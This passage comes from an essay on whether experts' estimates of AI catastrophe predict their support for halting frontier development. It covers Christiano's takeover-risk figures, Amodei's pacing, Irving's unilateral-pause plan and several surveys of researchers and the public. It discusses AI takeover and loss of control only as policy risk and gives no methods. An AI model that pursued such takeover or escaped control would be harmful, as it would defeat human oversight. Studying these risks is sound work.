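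In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes the 14 days, comparing them to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog instead of stopping the car.

### Christiano moves towards a pause

Paul Christiano has come closer to calling for a halt than anyone else in this group who works with a laboratory. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, September 9, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He wanted domestic and international coordination, and said that developers could do much on their own, including "slowing development as necessary". He sits on the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and attends meetings of the company's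 own board as a non-voting observer.

Ten weeks later Christiano was more alarmed. In a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and said it would be significantly higher if developers pressed ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50 percent chance of disaster in that case.

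Christiano now wants companies to stop improving training algorithms that others could easily steal. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now." He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. If a company later had to slow down because its models were behaving dangerously, a rival with the stolen methods could keep going. Pausing now would protect companies' ability to slow down then. He thought fixing security would take at least some months, possibly six to 12.

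He proposes that companies stop voluntarily, and they could resume once their security was good enough, even if nobody had solved alignment, so his proposal is not quite a halt. He was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view. Even so, he no longer fits among those who would simply carry on with safety research.

His estimate and his recommendation became more extreme together, as one would expect if the estimate drove the recommendation. But his argument about theft would be almost as strong with an estimate of 4 percent as with one of 10 percent. Both changes may have come from his belief that superintelligence could be very close. He now gives it about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year unless companies slow down.

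### The employees' statement

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* calls for tools to control the pace of development rather than a halt, on the grounds that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It gives no probability of catastrophe, so it is little evidence of how estimates relate to recommendations, except for signatories who gave a figure elsewhere, such as Amodei.

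The signatories include Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, co-founders of Anthropic, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

A later version of *Pacing the Frontier* lists 1,386 employees. In a comment on it, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs his own AI company, writes that the effort must be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". People who agree with him may want the tools but oppose using them until they are good enough.

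### Is a halt infeasible?

The heads of AI companies often say that they cannot stop alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic still released new models that month, although OpenAI held back a more powerful one. Geoffrey Irving told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing was "don't speed up a lot", and that they exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination.

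Irving thinks agreement among a handful of people, including the leaders of the laboratories, would be enough for a slowdown. Christiano also thought a pause would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Irving complained to Reed that the laboratory leaders want to discuss only measures that everyone takes together. When one of these leaders calls a halt infeasible, he is partly predicting his own behaviour. He may still be right, since the others might refuse, but his statement is weaker evidence than the same statement from an outsider.

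In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes how a company could pause alone without simply giving up its competitive position. It would announce that it had stopped frontier training, move the researchers who worked on it to alignment and to products built on existing models, and resume if no other company followed. It could define the pause to fit its own teams and work, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors.

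Irving was replying to Scott Alexander, who had argued against unilateral pauses and thought it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others did. Irving doubts that it would be easier, because a company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped. His own plan requires a similar judgement about when to resume, but only after the company has paused.

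The objection about authoritarian states is harder to answer this way. A pause by American companies that lasted longer than their lead could leave China ahead. Irving's plan limits this danger by letting the company resume, but then the pause may be too short to make much difference. Low odds of success are a good reason to work on something other than an enforced international halt, but they are a reason to oppose one only if the attempt would do harm or use up support that a better measure needs.

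### Research, influence and timing

Many safety researchers could probably lower the risk more by doing research than by campaigning. Someone who has spent ten years studying neural networks may be a poor lobbyist. This is a reason to choose research as a career, but it doesn't settle whether governments should impose a halt. A researcher may expect her work to cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, her campaigning to cut it by 0.001, and a halt to cut it by 10. She should then stay in research and hope that governments impose the halt.

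To count against the halt itself, the claim has to be that research would lower the risk faster if development continued. That view has some merit. Patel reports that Christiano thinks none of the current approaches has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the main hope is for AI systems to solve the problem during their own rapid improvement. A complete stop would delay those systems, although researchers could still study existing ones.

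Amodei used to think it was too early to stop. In his September essay, he says that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and studying their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He says today's models are an almost endless source of insight. So by his own account, this reason for not pausing no longer applies, and he relies on his other reasons.

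Another worry about timing is that an early pause would work badly. *We're not ready*, an older post, accepted that even slightly larger models would add to the danger, but warned that campaigning for a pause could produce a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved elsewhere. Governments might ban large training runs while algorithms improved and chips accumulated, so that progress would jump when the ban ended. The public may also not yet understand the issue well enough. A remark at the top of Patel's debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil reads, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

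People who join laboratories to influence them have a further reason not to call for a halt. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, and when job candidates choose Anthropic because of it, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

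Christiano's influence is different because his committee oversees safety at OpenAI. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can require the company to halt a model's release. One sceptic pointed out that this would not prevent the worst accidents, since most of the danger comes from training a model and using it inside the company. Christiano's position is therefore much more valuable if the committee can also influence training.

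### Supporters of a ban who would not sign

Some people have no public position on a halt but support one in private. In 2025 a small group circulated a short statement in favour of banning superintelligence among people who had worked on AI alignment or extinction risk, mostly outside the frontier companies. Some of them agreed with it and still declined to sign. Their reasons were varied:

- Several disliked the wording, found a term ambiguous, or wanted the statement to mention their own main concern.
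- Some felt qualified to judge technical facts but not policy, or did not consider themselves experts.
- Others feared that a ban would be permanent, or objected that the statement did not say how governments would lift it.
- Some wanted to save their limited political influence until a catastrophe made people listen, or simply did not want the publicity.

The organisers answered that governments can reverse any ban, as they could the bans on human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals. They thought a crisis would be useful only if the public already knew what experts believed. For people who did not want to sign alone, they suggested a promise to sign once enough others had. One reader thought the organisers should have asked researchers what they would sign before writing anything.

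The fear that a halt would become permanent deserves more weight than the organisers gave it. They accepted that a ban might outlast the danger, but one of them thought only a very long delay would be as bad as even a 1 percent higher risk of extinction. That view is much less plausible for someone who counts only people alive today. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the fear is wildly exaggerated. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as useful as its supporters say, people are unlikely to forget about it. Nuclear power is a less reassuring precedent, since several countries have kept restrictions on it that many experts consider excessive.

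Nobody counted how many people declined for each reason, and the group had approached people it expected to agree, so it would be wrong to infer that most silent researchers secretly want a ban. But silence is also poor evidence that a researcher opposes one, particularly for researchers like Hubinger and Nanda, who have spoken publicly about the danger.

### Does employment shape these views?

Many opponents of a halt would lose money if one happened. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is sincere, but objects to letting him set the pace while his company is winning the race. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market.

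Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of survival, and that he expected many colleagues would too. Zeteo asked whether they would still do so once the share sale had made them rich. Thomas's account of his feelings is believable, but it doesn't fully answer the charge, because a person can be sincere and still find it easier to believe that his own work is helping.

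Ties to AI companies may also influence researchers in ways other than money. In the discussion under *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one critic wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave in "low-integrity ways". The critic thought Christiano's new role would commit him to not speaking honestly about AI companies. Others brought up an agreement Christiano had signed when he left OpenAI in 2021, which barred him from criticising the company and which he had never mentioned in public. Kokotajlo refused to sign such an agreement in 2024, although he expected to lose his shares as a result.

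Christiano said he held no OpenAI shares and gave a detailed explanation, which one of the people who had raised the matter found reasonable. Another participant defended a division of labour: some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and give up part of their public voice, while others stay independent and speak freely. This works only if insiders can change what the institution does, which outsiders will find hard to check. Christiano wants the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

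In 2023, critics singled out Christiano for his silence about stopping AI and challenged researchers who would stop it in a saner world to say so publicly. He came close to saying so in November 2026, two months after joining OpenAI's board. His case counts against the simplest version of the charge, that a post at a laboratory keeps people quiet. The positions of MacAskill and Shlegeris also count against it, because both prefer other measures to a ban and neither works for a frontier company.

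A few cases can't show how strong the influence is in general, and neither can a comparison of employees with outsiders. People who want a halt are less likely to take a job at a frontier company and more likely to leave one, as Coxon did, so employees would be less supportive of a halt than outsiders even if no job had ever changed anyone's mind.

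## Surveys of researchers and the public

Irving puts the chance of catastrophe at about 50 percent and calls for a pause, while Amodei puts it at 25 percent and opposes one. Surveys could show how common each combination is, but only if they ask the same people how likely catastrophe is and which policy they support, and publish the two answers together. Most surveys about AI risk do only part of this.

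### AI researchers in 2023

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It wrote to people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences in the previous year. About 15 percent of those it reached, 2,778 researchers, took part.

One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A minority with much higher estimates pulled up the mean. Across several versions of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

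AI Impacts also asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred speed of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| The current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more people wanted faster progress than slower. The options did not include a halt, and someone who wants somewhat slower progress may well oppose one.

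The two totals don't show whether the researchers who worried about extinction were the ones who wanted to slow down. If 45 out of 100 researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more and 35 want slower progress, which roughly matches the survey, then anywhere from none to all of those 35 could be among the 45.

| How estimates and preferences might be related | Want slower progress, among the 45 with estimates of 10% or more | Want slower progress, among the 55 with lower estimates |
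|---|---|---|
| Only the worried want to slow down | 35 | 0 |
| No relation | 16 | 19 |
| Only the unworried want to slow down | 0 | 35 |

All three rows have the same totals. The third row is hard to believe, but the second is quite possible, since people may want slower progress because of jobs, misinformation or military uses of AI. Comparing each person's answers to the two questions would distinguish the three cases. AI Impacts published a reanalysis with open-source code in December 2024, so this comparison might take little extra work, if enough people received both questions.

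Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey may have been biased towards alarmism. The response rate was 15 percent, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. The survey is also three years old, and AI has changed so much since then that its figures are best treated as a record of what researchers thought at the time.

### Have researchers moved towards a halt?

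More than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, November 7, 2026). In 2023, only 35 percent preferred slower progress. Opinion has probably shifted, but the 2023 question concerned AI progress in general, while the newer one concerned only the frontier.

A more basic problem with the new figure is that it doesn't separate support for halting AI development from support for slowing it. A majority for "slowing or stopping" could consist of 50 percent who want to slow down and 5 percent who want to stop, or the reverse. Both Amodei and Yudkowsky would belong to this majority.

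Other surveys suggest that most researchers do not think of extinction first. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the answers that researchers are mostly not fixated on the existential threat. This is compatible with a median estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5 percent chance and mass misinformation a 95 percent chance could reasonably name misinformation as her main worry and still think a 5 percent chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt.

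Forecasts of how risk depends on the speed of AI progress are more relevant to policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of the world's population by 2100. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt.

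An expert who accepts these figures has some reason to want a slowdown, even though neither is close to certainty. But the figures don't show that a slowdown would cut the risk by four fifths. If progress is slow, that might be because powerful AI is hard to build, and forcing a slowdown when it is easy to build could reduce the risk much less.

Risk estimates and policy views could also be correlated without either causing the other. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that some saw AI as a tool people can control, while others saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Someone with the second outlook will tend to give a higher p(doom) and to doubt that testing or company safeguards will work. A correlation between high estimates and support for a halt might then mostly reflect disagreement about the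 alternatives to a halt, as it did in the dispute between MacAskill and MIRI.

### Safety leaders and their priorities

In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed the people due to attend. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. These 59 put the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" at a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. Half of the answers were between 14 and 50 percent, nine people answered 70 percent or more, and the highest answer was 95 percent.

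Most of these people therefore had moderate estimates, which makes them exactly the group one would want to ask about a halt. The organisers asked them about spending instead:

- 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state.
- On average, they wanted slightly fewer resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI.
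- When asked to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more money, they most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States.
- Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14 fields.

The low ranking of technical research may be weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that people with moderate estimates prefer research to political action. The question was about additional money, and technical research may already have received more than the other fields. Advocacy could also mean campaigning for a halt, for safety standards, or for better whistleblower protection. One respondent wanted a separate category for a slowdown, pause or moratorium, and would have given it much more. It is unknown how many of the other 58 would have done the same.

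The organisers compared some answers person by person. People who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), and timelines accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in estimates. Timelines were more clearly related to views on spending, as those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the problem of misaligned AI and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. If the same is true of support for a halt, how soon someone expects powerful AI might predict their recommendation better than their p(doom) does. That would fit Christiano, who became more alarmed about timing and moved towards a pause.

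The sample is far from representative even of people who worry about AI. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen attendees partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, then gave them memos by central members of that cluster. Some of those memos, the critic said, promoted the priority that ranked first in the survey. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading the memos. Both agreed that the event selected for people who take existential risk seriously. Others noted that supporters of an immediate pause and researchers at MIRI form separate clusters, so the summit could easily have understated support for a halt.

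### Agreement on the danger, disagreement on red lines

A red line is a limit that, if crossed, should trigger a major response from developers or governments. A warning sign that triggers a halt would be one example. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers about red lines for AI systems that do AI research. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

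Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they were split on whether red lines were a good idea, while almost all favoured transparency measures, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their own research.

Their objections had little to do with how likely disaster was:

- A precise threshold, such as a score on a particular test, may have little connection with the danger it is meant to represent, while a vague one is hard to enforce.
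- Verifying compliance could require intrusive surveillance.
- A limit set too early could block useful work, and one set too late would be useless.

One researcher at a frontier company thought systems might pass any threshold chosen now without much happening, which would make the limit look silly in hindsight. A person could raise this objection whether their p(doom) was 5 percent or 50 percent.

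These interviews are good evidence that shared concern does not lead to agreement on policy, but weaker evidence about halts. Field and colleagues didn't publish a p(doom) for each participant, and someone who thinks red lines are too crude might prefer an immediate pause to a conditional one. The interviews also took place a year before the break-ins and pauses of summer 2026, which may have changed some minds. Although the paper reports objections to red lines at length, Krueger himself has called for an international ban.

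Field and colleagues also found that researchers at frontier companies regularly discussed AI that improves itself and mostly saw a clear path towards it, while academics were more sceptical. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen predictions of limits fail, and sceptics replied that companies have an incentive to impress investors. In a survey that combined the two groups, a link between respondents' estimates and the policies they support could reflect only where they work.

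### One audience before and after a talk

On March 11, 2026, Soares gave a short talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of the about 180 people who attended, 89 completed a survey both before and after the event.

Kestin and Soares used nearly the same extinction question as AI Impacts, but told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The answers are therefore much closer than an ordinary p(doom) to an estimate of the risk if development continues. Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

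| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the risk at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Agree that it should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, but only 57 percent put the risk at 40 percent or higher. At least 36 percent of the audience must therefore have agreed while giving a lower estimate, which shows that people can treat AI risk as a global priority without being nearly certain of catastrophe.

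But people can support making AI risk a global priority without supporting a halt. The priority question repeats the wording of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed while continuing to build frontier models. Estimates of the risk and support for making it a priority both rose after the talk, but the higher estimates need not have caused the greater support. Soares had argued that the danger was extreme, which could have influenced both answers directly.

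Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show that experts find the argument unconvincing, but the result is a reason not to assume that researchers would react as an audience does. People who choose to attend a talk about everyone dying are also unusual, and the speaker co-wrote the study.

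### Estimates compared with personal limits

A survey of national security practitioners comes closest to measuring how much risk people would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Most had worked for the US government. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, while most put the chance lower.

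Respondents also named the highest chance of catastrophe they thought society should tolerate for the wealth and power that leading in AI could bring. About 35 percent set the limit below 1 percent, and 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, including 12 percent who would accept a risk of 20 percent or more. Another 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit.

Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each person's estimate with that person's own limit:

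| Estimated risk compared with own limit | Share of the 56 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

Unlike the other surveys, this study compares each person's risk estimate with their own acceptable limit. It shows that people can find the risk unacceptable without being nearly certain of catastrophe, since most respondents had low estimates. The study's foreword overstates the result by saying that a majority of respondents put the risk at or above the acceptable limit. Thirty-four people did, which is a majority of the 56 who answered both questions but less than a third of the full sample. Because the answers were ranges, the estimates of the nine people in the middle row might also be slightly below their limits.

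The policy question closest to whether development should stop asked respondents to choose between speed and safety. About 32 percent leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, 29 percent favoured speed, and 38 percent wanted a balance. The 61 percent who consider the risk to be at or above their limit are 34 of 56 respondents, while the 32 percent who put safety first are about 35 of 111. These two groups could be almost entirely the same people or mostly different ones, so the percentages do not show whether many people tolerate a danger they call unacceptable.

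Someone can strongly prioritise safety without wanting a halt. These respondents rated international coordination lowest among the measures for reducing catastrophic risk, which suggests that many would doubt a treaty even if they found the danger intolerable. However, 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements for weapons that use AI.

Respondents' estimates in the same survey depended heavily on the event. They gave a median probability of 33 percent that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. The typical respondent would count as a moderate on the first question and as having a low estimate on the second. The institute recruited people through professional networks rather than at random, and the Future of Life Institute, which organised both open letters, supported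 the project.

### The American public

Polls of the public have much larger and more representative samples, but ask vaguer questions. In September 2026, soon after Coxon's resignation, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The poll distinguished between slowing AI development and stopping it, and Americans wanted to slow it but not stop it. This is the clearest sign that worry about AI is more common than support for a halt.

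It doesn't follow that Americans would oppose a halt if they thought catastrophe more likely. Someone who worries that AI will harm people may expect accidents, crime or a few deaths. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a more specific result from the same month: about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. But "moderate" could mean 2 percent to one person and 40 percent to another.

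AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 27 percent thought the speed was about right. A person who chose "too fast" might want anything from a slightly slower pace to a permanent ban.

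Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, yet 76 percent of Democrats and only 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Something other than concern about control probably explains much of that 22-point gap. President Trump had spoken against slowing down because of competition with China, and party loyalty could have influenced the answers. Concern about jobs also affects opinion. A truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders said his main concern was that self-driving trucks would replace him.

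Asking the public for exact probabilities would not necessarily help, because the answers can depend heavily on the format. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage, but about one in 15 million when they answered with one chance in some number. The first estimate would appear high enough to justify a halt under many of the decision models, while the second would fall below even Russell's limit.

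### The missing table

Nobody appears to have published a table showing how many AI researchers prefer each policy, broken down by their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Such a table would be needed to find out whether people support a halt only when they are nearly certain of catastrophe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues came closest, but they compared estimates with acceptable risk instead of with support for a halt.

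Researchers would have to specify the event and the period, and ask respondents to estimate the risk both if development continues and if governments attempt a halt. Without the second estimate, researchers could mistake doubts that a halt can be enforced for tolerance of risk.

The policy question would need more choices than fast and slow, like those in an online forum's *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*. Its options include never building human-level AI, shutting AI down for decades, pausing now in one country, pausing now only if the whole world does, pausing after a major disaster, and regulating AI so heavily that progress becomes very slow. Many people would reject a pause by one country but accept a global one, and their answers to a question about "a pause" wouldn't show this.

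The sample would also have to be large. A survey would need answers from roughly 400 researchers with moderate risk estimates to measure, within about 5 percentage points, how many of them want a halt. If a third of researchers have moderate estimates, the survey would need about 1,200 respondents. If only 2 percent are nearly certain of catastrophe, it would include just 24 of them, with a margin of error of about 20 points. To reduce that margin, the organisers would have to recruit more people with extreme views and count them separately so they don't skew the results for the whole field.

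*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a related survey of experts in the United States and China on the risks of AI and the most promising remedies. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but also possible agreement across borders. The survey would be especially useful for judging an international halt, since nearly all the evidence about combined estimates and policies comes from Americans and Europeans.

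People's actions may still differ from what they say they would support. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests a pledge under which researchers would stop working on AI capabilities for some months if enough colleagues at all the frontier companies promised the same. If signers also gave their p(doom), the pledge would show which estimates are held by researchers willing to stop their own work.
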